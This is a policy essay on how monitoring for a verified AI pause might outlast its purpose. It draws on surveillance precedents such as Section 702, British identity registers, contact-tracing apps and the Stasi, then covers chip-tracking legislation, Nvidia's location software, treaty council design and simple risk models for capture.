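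The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the program. Congress then ended bulk collection, left the records with the phone companies, and let the NSA request those connected to particular suspects. The NSA closed this smaller program in 2019, after technical problems caused it to receive records it had no right to.

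Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal bill four days earlier, but the Senate did not pass its own version until May. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final law. After the lapse, the FBI could still use the power in investigations that had started before the deadline.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been harder to end. Congress passed it in 2008 to give parts of an earlier surveillance program a legal basis. Intelligence agencies use it to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and in doing so they also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. FBI analysts improperly searched the material for information about the January 2021 Capitol riot, the racial justice protests of 2020 and American politicians, according to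 AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter from advocacy groups that says the improper searches also covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Congress had renewed Section 702 at every earlier deadline, but in April 2026 it agreed only to short extensions while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for information about Americans. The law lapsed on 12 June, and the immediate cause was a dispute over an appointment. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that the parties were close to another extension when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official without demonstrated national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then withdrew their support, and the House rejected the extension by 218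 votes to 198.

Collection continued after the law lapsed. The statute lets agencies keep collecting until the court's latest yearly approval runs out in March 2027, and companies that refuse to cooperate risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The surveillance will therefore continue for nine months after the lapse even if Congress never renews the law.

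In November, Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore and extend FISA Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). By the middle of that month, Congress hadn't decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill.

Legislators are also short of information. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that in a March ruling the court criticized search filters that gave analysts access to Americans' messages without the required approvals. The government missed a September legal deadline to publish the ruling or a summary.

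Officials have fought harder for Section 702 than for the law behind the phone-records program. Usefulness explains this better than the sunset clauses alone, since both laws lasted about 18 years. The phone-records program had produced little, and the NSA had already closed it. By the government's own figure, Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. A pause law with an expiry date would also have to end any orders and licenses that officials had issued under it, or inspectors could keep working after the law lapsed.

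### Two British registers

Britain created a national register within weeks of entering World War II. Officials recorded more than 40 million people, gave each an identity card, and used the register for conscription, rationing and planning the workforce. By a count that opponents of identity cards often cite, the register's official uses grew from three to 39 by 1950. Police began routinely asking for the card during ordinary stops.

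In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his identity card to a policeman in London. The courts upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for routinely using a wartime law in peacetime. The law would stay in force until the government formally declared the emergency over, which the Labour government that took office in 1945 had never done. Rationing, which relied on the identity register, was still going on. A new Conservative government abolished the cards in February 1952.

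The records stayed in use after the cards were gone. The National Health Service (NHS), which had begun in 1948, took over the wartime register as the basis of its central list of patients and kept updating it for decades. People's wartime registration numbers became their NHS numbers. This was also function creep, although most patients would probably consider it a sensible use of an existing list.

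Parliament created a second register in 2006, in peacetime. Ministers said it would help against terrorism, identity fraud and illegal immigration. Both parties in the coalition that took office in 2010 had promised to scrap it. They passed a law that canceled the identity cards and gave ministers two months to destroy the data. By February 2011, contractors had shredded about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes.

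Removal was easy partly because only about 15,000 people had cards and hardly any public services depended on them. It would have been much harder if the coalition had arrived ten years later, when hospitals, banks and employers might all have been checking the register. The coalition kept a separate system of biometric cards for foreign residents, and another Labour government announced a digital identity scheme in September 2025.

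### Two ways to trace contacts

Singapore launched an app called TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near somebody with COVID. Phones exchanged temporary codes by Bluetooth and stored the codes they received. If a user tested positive, the health ministry asked for the phone's log. The ministry had the keys to turn the codes back into phone numbers.

A minister had promised that data from TraceTogether, Singapore's Covid contact-tracing system, would be used only for contact tracing. But Singapore's criminal procedure law let the police demand any data they needed for an investigation, and in January 2021 the government told parliament that this included TraceTogether data. Police had already used it in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime. The government shut down the system in February 2023 and deleted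 the data, except for the records from the murder case.

Apple and Google built a different system into their phones' software. Phones again exchanged changing codes, but nobody had a key that linked the codes to people. A user who tested positive could upload the secret numbers their phone had used to generate its recent codes. Every other phone downloaded these numbers and checked privately for a match. The server held no record of who had met whom, so the police could not demand one.

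Germany used both approaches, so they can be compared within one legal system. Its official warning app used the Apple-Google design. Many restaurants also used a private app, Luca, which kept encrypted guest records for health offices. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a death outside a restaurant obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca through the local health office, even though German law already forbade this use. They could not have obtained a guest list from the official app because it did not keep one.

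The narrower design had drawbacks. Health officials could not use it to map an outbreak, and researchers found it hard to measure how many infections it prevented. It also gave two companies considerable power over public health policy. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to share the places they had visited. Monitoring that sends a rival government only hashes, as in Cankaya's design, involves a similar trade-off.

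### Whether distrust outlasts the apparatus

Matthew Barnett's claim is about people's habits, which could survive even if the surveillance were removed completely. He pointed to eastern Germany, where the effects of communist rule on politics are still visible. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people.

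In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch tested whether the Stasi's spying itself did lasting damage. About one in 800 residents was an informer in the least infiltrated counties, and about one in 100 in the most infiltrated. Simply comparing these counties would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state.

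The researchers therefore compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each district had its own Stasi administration, and some recruited more heavily than others, so neighboring counties could be similar in most respects but have different numbers of informers. The researchers used the general level of spying in each district to isolate differences that did not come from local conditions.

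People in counties with more informers trusted strangers and institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. They answered the survey questions on trust more than a decade after the Stasi closed. The main weakness of this evidence is that districts might have differed in other policies that also affected trust, though the researchers checked for several of these.

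*The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) gives three reasons not to attribute every difference between East and West Germany to communism. Before the war, the future East already had a larger working class, a higher share of women at work and lower church attendance. The war and the occupation then affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of the East German population also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left weren't a random sample.

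This weakens Barnett's example, because some of the political differences he attributes to communist rule may predate it. It weakens the Stasi study much less, because that study compares East Germans with other East Germans. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of his claim, that when a state recruits people to inform secretly on their neighbors and colleagues, distrust can last for decades after the informing stops.

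Unlike the Stasi's informants, most chip monitoring, such as a power meter in a data center, would give people no reason to suspect their friends. But an informant scheme inside AI companies, or inspectors who read employees' messages, could plausibly damage trust among researchers. Public rules and legal protection for the accused, neither of which the Stasi offered, might limit the harm. The Stasi also blackmailed people and ruined careers, so lab inspections in a democracy would probably do no more harm than the Stasi did.

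Deleting every record when a pause ends could also destroy the only proof that inspectors had abused their powers. In the winter of 1989–90, East Germans occupied Stasi offices to stop the staff from destroying the files, and a 1991 law let people read what the Stasi had written about them. Researchers under an AI pause might similarly want the files kept on them before anybody destroyed the rest.

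### Which features went with removal

The table compares the six cases on three features that might explain how they ended.

| Case | Expired unless renewed | Central record | Who came to rely on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | Yes | Bulk phone records until 2015 | Few, for the phone program | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Yes | Yes | Intelligence agencies and the White House | Lapsed in 2026, but collection continues |
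| Wartime register | No | Yes | Many government agencies, then the NHS | Cards ended in 1952; the records lived on |
| 2006 register | No | Yes | Hardly anyone | Destroyed in 2011 |
| TraceTogether | No | The ministry held the keys and the uploaded logs | Health officials, police rarely | Shut down in 2023; one case's records kept |
| Apple-Google system | No | No record of contacts | Health agencies, for alerts | Switched off after the pandemic |

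Whether a surveillance system survives seems to depend most on whether other users rely on it. The wartime register and Section 702 had become part of other people's daily work, and both survived in some form after their formal end. The 2006 register had few users and disappeared completely. Expiry dates explain less, because Congress kept both American powers for 18 years, while Britain and Singapore removed newer systems sooner without such dates. But the dates did give opponents a chance in 2020 and 2026, when they needed only to block a renewal.

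Six cases are too few to establish this firmly, especially since they stand out for their contrasts. Systems that failed early may also have had few users because people expected them to fail.

If the pattern holds, a chip registry would be hard to remove, because each new use, even a reasonable one, would add an office that objected to closing it. Sealed computers that check compliance with a fixed rule and then discard the data would attract fewer new users.

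Companies are in some ways better placed than citizens to get monitoring removed. The largest owners of AI chips have lawyers and lobbyists, and they would know who was inspecting them. But some might not want the monitoring to end. Higgs notes that some business leaders profited when wartime controls restricted competition. An established AI company might likewise come to value a licensing system that kept newcomers out.

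Monitoring an AI pause is also less likely to anger the public. Britain's identity cards became unpopular because police asked ordinary people to show them, and the phone-records program became unpopular because it covered nearly everyone. Few voters would notice a list of chips in warehouses, so the least intrusive part of the monitoring could last longest. Files on individual researchers are closer to the surveillance cases, but they would cover too few people to start a mass protest.

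Before a pause began, a government could pass a law barring other agencies from using the registry and making its data inadmissible in unrelated cases. A minister's promise would not be enough, because the general law may already give the police access, as it did in Singapore. Even a legal ban can fail, as it did in Mainz, so it would be safer not to collect the most sensitive data.

### Cases that could test this

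Contact-tracing apps would make a better sample than the six cases here. Dozens of governments launched them within a few months, for the same purpose but with different designs and laws. Researchers could record whether each app kept a central record, whether the law limited its use, whether police ever obtained its data, and when the government deleted that data. They would have to compare countries with similar courts and police, because governments that respected privacy may also have preferred the narrower design, without a central record. If centralized apps still led to more police access, that would be good evidence for building narrow systems. If courts and laws explained nearly all the difference, legislators could do more than engineers to limit police access.

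Section 702 will provide another test. If Congress hasn't renewed it by March 2027, the agencies should lose their authority to collect under it. Outsiders could watch whether they stop the surveillance, continue it under a different legal power, or persuade a court to let them continue. If they find a lawful substitute, that would suggest that ending one statute does little to stop surveillance when officials still want the information.

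Researchers could test Barnett's claim about distrust by surveying employees of AI companies before and after inspectors arrive. Some companies will probably admit outside evaluators earlier than others, and the later ones could serve as a comparison. Researchers should ask whether people still raise doubts with colleagues, share unfinished ideas and trust their managers. They should continue the survey for several years after the inspectors leave, because if trust recovered within a year, the harm would be much smaller than what the Stasi left behind.

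## Chip tracking that is being built without a pause

Some of the monitoring a pause would need may exist even if no government agrees to one. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, smugglers get around the restrictions, and Congress and Nvidia now want to know where the chips end up. Critics can fairly blame a pause only for monitoring that would not have existed without it.

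### The Chip Security Act

Sponsors of the Chip Security Act want to stop buyers abroad from passing advanced American chips on to China. The original bill would have required location checks on every covered chip within 180 days (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A House committee approved a looser version 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted exported chips.

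The bill allows several kinds of mechanism. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, describes three:

- **Inspection.** Auditors visit the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips and count them.
- **Company attestation.** An American company or its subsidiary certifies that it can account for all its chips and keeps them under continuous, secure control. This would suit an American cloud company with data centers abroad.
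- **Signals from the chip.** The chip answers messages, called pings, from a trusted server at a known location.

Any one of these methods would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose which. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which owners might anticipate and move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the worry is reasonable, and short-notice visits would largely remove it. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals were the cheapest of the three methods, according to Infobae.

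Under the committee's text, companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when they found signs of tampering. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

Stronger mechanisms might follow. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, new chips might not need them until late 2030.

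The provisions that Rehman quotes set deadlines for starting the tracking but no end date. Without a sunset clause, the requirement would last until Congress repealed it. Some supporters of tighter controls would welcome this. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the chip bills before Congress would write export controls into law so that no future president could bargain them away.

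As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to include the act in the final defense authorization bill. The Senate's version included it and two related bills in November, but the White House had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, the head of one advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. Negotiators could still drop the measures, as they dropped another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the final defense bill a year earlier.

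### How a signal limits where a chip can be

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The time between a server's ping and the chip's answer therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds:

4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 km

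The chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because light travels about a third more slowly through optical fiber and cables rarely run straight.

A chip's owner can delay its answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the answer arrive early. A fast answer can therefore rule out China, while a slow one proves little, because the network may have been busy. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance, which makes chips near a border hard to place. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so if a server there got an answer after 2 milliseconds, the chip could be on either side of the border.

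The server must also verify which chip is answering. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for chips already in China. Each chip could sign its answers with a secret key stored in its hardware. The check would be only as reliable as the key's protection, which might defeat an ordinary smuggler but perhaps not a hostile state.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip is doing. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet and train a model on them without moving them. The Commerce Department's November rules are meant to restrict this. Verifying a pause would still require checks on the computation itself, such as Cankaya's taps and reruns.

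Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would give American officials no way to disable a diverted chip, even if they found it in China.

### What Nvidia already does

Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centers. The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

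On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The tool would let them prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia would also keep sending staff to check chips at customers' sites. The rule could affect companies including Australia's IREN and the Dutch-based Nebius, according to Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*.

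Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-center chips, or about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate companies have made so far. The share will probably grow, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or punish companies that ignore it. No legislature voted for this tracking, so Nvidia could extend or drop it without a legislature's approval.

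The announcement makes it harder to argue that mandatory tracking can't work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm Foster's account.

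Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. But Nvidia is unlikely to have required its customers to use the software two weeks later if it could not locate chips at least roughly. That doesn't show how well the tracking works against a customer who wants to fool it, so the association's word "untested" may be fair. Nvidia and the Commerce Department could test this by asking a few customers to move some chips secretly, then counting how many moves the software detected and how many false alarms it raised.

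It is also uncertain how much smuggling the software would have to catch. In October, Nvidia said the known chip diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That need not contradict Scher and colleagues' estimate of up to a million smuggled H100s, because Nvidia was describing only the cases that officials and journalists had found.

### From tracking to a license

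Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip. The chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. Officials could then both detect that a chip had reached China and make it of little use there by refusing it a license.

That would turn verification into enforcement, which would apply to lawful owners too. The effect would depend largely on how often chips had to renew their licenses. A single check at installation would give the licensing office little power afterwards, but would also do little about chips stolen later. With monthly renewal, a stolen chip would stop working within a month, and so would any other chip whose owner had lost the office's approval. Governments might use this power for political ends as well as against smugglers.

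Nvidia objected to this kind of control in August 2025, when some policymakers were suggesting off switches for exported chips. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia argued that even a backdoor built for good reasons would be a dangerous vulnerability, because hackers could use it too.

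This objection is much stronger against licensing than against location checks. Hackers who broke into a location server would learn where chips were, which is bad but limited. If they could block or revoke licenses, they might shut down data centers in many countries at once. Requiring Fleet Intelligence also doesn't clearly contradict what Nvidia said in 2025, because customers know they are running the software, but Foster's plan would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

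China's objection is about who would have access. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defense authorization as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

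The dispute could make a later pause harder to verify. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust tracking features that American engineers designed to enforce American law, so a treaty would need hardware that both sides had examined. American controls may also lead Chinese companies to use more chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, and Nvidia's software doesn't cover those chips. An export tracking system could therefore grow every year while covering a smaller share of the computing power that most worries American negotiators.

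### What a pause would add

The table compares the measures that the United States and Nvidia are pursuing anyway with those a pause would need.

| Monitoring | Existing or proposed without a pause | What a verified pause would add |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Nvidia's software abroad; checks on exported chips if Congress passes the act | Chips inside the United States, and Chinese-made chips |
| Records | An optional federal record of exported chips and their users | A register that rival governments share |
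| Inspection | Nvidia's site visits; audits under the act | Foreign inspectors, including in American data centers |
| Use | Restrictions on who may rent chips remotely | Checks on what the chips compute |
| Control | Foster's licensing plan | Possibly a rival government's say over licenses |
| Research | None of these measures | Interviews with researchers, and limits on some topics |

A pause might add little to the tracking of chips abroad. If the act passes without an end date, American officials could still be tracking exported chips in 2040, even if nobody has ever paused AI development. Fear of a permanent chip register is therefore also a reason to object to the act, or at least to ask Congress to add a sunset clause.

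A treaty might even limit this tracking. China could refuse to join unless the monitoring applied equally to both countries and expired on a set date, as the INF inspections did. China now has no say over what the Commerce Department records or for how long.

But the act covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. In the figures Davidson used for Plan A, the United States begins with about 80% of the world's computing power. A pause would have to monitor most of that for the first time, along with the Chinese chips that are outside American jurisdiction. It would also add more intrusive checks on what chips compute and what researchers do. Most of the critics' concerns are about these additions, so the existence of export controls doesn't answer them.

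A pause could also make the existing tracking harder to end. Congress can repeal an American law, and Nvidia can change its terms of sale. But once a treaty relied on the same system, ending the tracking might break a promise to China, and other governments would by then have passed their own tracking laws.

Using one register for both purposes would create a further problem, because it would have to lose both before it became obsolete. Suppose that by 2045 there is a 30% chance that the United States has stopped policing chip exports to China and a 70% chance that the pause has ended. If the two are independent, the chance that the register has lost both purposes is:

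0.3 × 0.7 = 21%

A register that served only the pause would have a 70% chance of losing its purpose. The gap between it and a register that also served export controls would be smaller in reality, because better relations between the two countries might end both the controls and the pause.

Rehman, who supports a pause, wants the Commerce Department to keep its export records partly because they could help verify a treaty later. The records could save inspectors months of searching through old sales data. Using export-control records to verify a pause would still be function creep, though in the opposite direction from the kind critics usually describe.

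The parties could reduce the risk by copying the export records once, when a pause began, and keeping the treaty's register separate from then on. Companies would then have to report some of the same facts twice. Keeping the register separate would also require a law forbidding American export officials to use the treaty's data, because the US government would receive all of it under an agreement like the MIRI draft.

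## Who would hold the controls, and whether future choices stay open

A chip register gives its holders power if they can also decide who may use the chips. Under the MIRI draft, that authority would belong mainly to the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The two governments would set and pay the technical body's budget, and they would appoint and recall its Director-General. Either government could veto any of the body's decisions.

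Scher and colleagues suggest that transparency, narrow authority and control by several parties would reduce the risk of misuse. How much each would help depends on the kind of misuse.

### How monitoring could turn into power

The worst outcome would be capture, in which one government, or a group inside it, uses the monitoring to make its power practically impossible to remove, though lesser abuses could come first.

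The most direct abuse would be to deny computing power to a rival. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips. It would normally approve transfers between members, but each Council member can veto its decisions, so either founder could stop a French company from receiving chips it had bought in Taiwan. An American or Chinese inspector could also refuse to approve the company's training run. Taiwan would have no seat on the Council, though the Council could cap its chip production. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would accept inspections without joining, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

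Splitting the keys would prevent this only if it took two governments to refuse. According to Windows Central, Vitalik Buterin has proposed a different arrangement, in which industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that kept running only if it received three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signers could not shut down a rival and keep their own data centers running. But the control would be crude. Buterin wants it to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two, and any one signer could stop every device by withholding its signature.

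The founders could also exempt their own projects. The draft lets the technical body authorize training above the 10^24 FLOP limit for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and any other use the Director-General considers safe. Two governments that wanted to keep building stronger systems together could call the work a safety test. Military and intelligence data centers might also get fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

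A country that suspected another of cheating would need the Council's consent for a challenge inspection. The Council decides by consensus, so the suspected country could block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections, has a much better rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it, and the suspected country has no vote. A wider Council with that rule would probably be the best check on secret exemptions. The technical body could also publish the size and purpose of every exempted training run.

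Through inspection, the two founding governments would learn what every serious laboratory was doing, because both would receive whatever the technical body learned from licensed training runs. The draft requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but not from those two governments. Publishing the information would make this problem worse, and enlarging the Council would give more members access to it. Courts could award damages, but a company would first have to prove that a competitor had learned its methods from an inspector. Technical safeguards are more promising, such as the sealed computers that Cankaya and Harack and colleagues propose, which would report only whether the work was allowed.

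Each government would have the most power over its own researchers, because national agencies would watch them and punish violations. An official could use an interview about algorithms to ask about a researcher's politics, or treat a critic's work as restricted research. The other founder would have little reason to object. Independent courts could limit this abuse if researchers can see their files and appeal a ban on their work, but courts would offer little protection in China. The draft's whistleblower rules protect people who report violations of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction. They might not protect an official who revealed that colleagues were using the files against political opponents, so negotiators should extend the rules to cover reports of misused monitoring.

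Finally, a single founder could use its veto on the Council to keep the pause from ending. It might do this because it sincerely feared superintelligence or because the pause preserved its lead, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. A court could enforce an expiry date, but it can't judge whether superintelligence is safe. The treaty could also require the Council to publish its evidence each time it extended the limits.

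### Why a bigger Council is not always safer

Adding members makes it harder for the whole Council to abuse its powers together, but it also adds governments that can obstruct. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the controls, and a 10% chance of wanting to keep the pause going after it should end:

| Council | Abuse gets enough votes | Opponents can block the end of the pause |
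|---|---|---|
| Two members, both must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Five members, all must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five members, three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority voting does well on both counts, but it would let three smaller powers outvote the United States and China on a very dangerous technology. The founders would probably refuse to join on those terms. Governments also vote with their allies, so joint abuse is more likely than the table suggests.

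A treaty could use different rules for different decisions. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action. Consensus suits enforcement because disabling someone's chips by mistake does serious harm. Extending the pause could require a new majority vote each time, so that no single government could prolong it.

Disputes about misuse would need a separate judge. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself. The complaint could then go to the Executive Council, where a founder could presumably block a finding against itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can refer disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft has no such provision.

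### What option value measures

People who favor a pause often say it keeps choices open. Economists have a precise version of this argument. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for waiting before developing wild land permanently.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a simple two-period model. The owner of a valley can develop it now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what development is worth.

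Suppose that an undeveloped valley is worth nothing to the owner. Developing it now brings 3 in the first period. In the second period, a developed valley either gains 10 or loses 8, with equal chances:

Develop now: 3 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 4

Wait, learn, then choose: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The owner should wait. After bad news the valley stays as it is, and the owner avoids the loss of 8. An owner who forgot about learning would decide on averages and expect later development to be worth only 1, so developing now would look better, by 4 to 1. Option value is the difference between choosing after learning and choosing on averages:

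option value = average of the best choices − best choice on average = 5 − 1 = 4

Fisher shows that this difference can't be negative, because in the model the owner can always ignore the new information. The difference also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. But if developing now brought 5 in the first period instead of 3, it would beat waiting by 6 to 5. Option value is therefore a reason to wait, but not always a sufficient one.

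For AI, building superintelligence corresponds to developing the valley. The comparison depends on whether people would learn much during a pause. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanson in effect denies this assumption when he objects that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them. A pause that stopped most useful experiments could leave governments nearly as ignorant after ten years as they were at the start.

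Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD notes in its account of the theory that a policy's costs may also be irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forward. If a pause delays an AI-developed cure for a disease by five years, the people who die of the disease in those years are permanently harmed, even though others can still benefit from the technology.

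Monitoring is another choice that people may be unable to undo. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether an effect would fade by itself and whether people could reverse it if they tried. By that standard, a meter on a power cable is highly reversible, while a captured Council might not be reversible at all. The chance that monitoring closes off future choices therefore weakens the argument that a pause keeps them open.

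### Keeping the brake pedal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. According to Quartz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, described the present situation to CNN by saying, "All I have is a gas pedal. I don't have a brake pedal."

Clark argued for building the means to pause but did not address what should happen to them afterwards. His argument extends fairly naturally to keeping them. If governments lifted a pause and the next generation of AI systems behaved alarmingly, rivals could confirm a new halt within days, provided inspectors still had a current chip register and access to the data centers. If governments had dismantled the monitoring, they might argue about inspection terms while development continued.

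Anthropic notes that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, partly because the parties had to develop trust as well as infrastructure. A second regime would probably take less time, because engineers would already have working designs and each government would know how the other side had behaved during the first pause. The governments might also trust each other more if they had removed the monitoring when they promised to.

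If the monitoring stays in place and nobody captures it, governments can let AI development continue or stop it again. If the monitoring is removed, they can still let development continue, but stopping it again would take longer. If someone captures the monitoring, whoever holds the controls decides whether development continues or stops. The brake-pedal argument therefore depends heavily on how likely capture is.

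### How long the benefit might outweigh the risk

Nobody has measured that likelihood, but a simple model shows what different guesses imply. Let *c* be the chance of capture in any one year. The chance that capture happens within *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*

With a yearly chance of 0.5%:

Over 10 years: 1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 5%

Over 50 years: 1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

Now suppose that the pause lowers the chance of an equally bad catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 10 percentage points. The added risk of capture equals this benefit when:

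1 − 0.995^*t* = 0.10, so *t* = log 0.9 ÷ log 0.995 ≈ 21 years

The table gives the number of years until the two balance under other guesses.

| Yearly chance of capture | Pause cuts catastrophe by 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 51 | 105 | 223 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| 1% | 2 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| 2% | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

By the same arithmetic, a critic who expects a 2% yearly risk and a small benefit should reject monitoring that lasts more than a year, while a defender who uses the most favorable numbers should accept more than two centuries of it.

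The model leaves out the risk that a few people might seize power through AI even if nobody paused. If that risk were 0.2% a year and the pause removed it, only the difference between the two risks would count against the monitoring, and the balance point would move from 21 years to about 38.

It also assumes that the yearly risk never changes. Good design could lower the risk, and a yearly risk of 0.1% instead of 0.5% would move the balance point to 105 years. But the risk could also grow as more agencies came to rely on the monitoring. If it started at 0.2% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each year, the balance point would come after about 13 years, even though the first years were safer than in the original example.

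The 10-point benefit is uncertain too. The model includes the full benefit from the start of the pause, although a six-month pause would probably achieve less than a ten-year one. It omits the good that AI would have done in the meantime, and the danger that the pause collapses and a compute overhang makes catastrophe more likely. Some captured regimes might also fall after a few decades, which would make capture less bad than extinction.

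### Whether to keep the monitoring after the pause

Twenty-one years would be a poor choice of removal date, even for someone who accepted every number in the example. By the time a pause ends, it has already delivered its benefit or failed to. Keeping the monitoring for another year then makes sense only if that year's benefit exceeds that year's risk:

yearly benefit = chance that another pause becomes necessary × extra risk of catastrophe from having to rebuild first

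Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that governments need to pause again, and that the delay while they rebuilt the monitoring would add 10 points to the risk of catastrophe:

0.05 × 10 points = 0.5 points a year

That equals the 0.5% yearly risk of capture. If governments could rebuild the monitoring quickly and the delay added only 2 points, the benefit would fall to 0.1 points and they should remove the monitoring. If rebuilding was slow and the chance of needing another pause was 10% each year, the benefit would be 1 point and they should keep the monitoring. Storing equipment and training people to reinstall it would therefore make removal safer.

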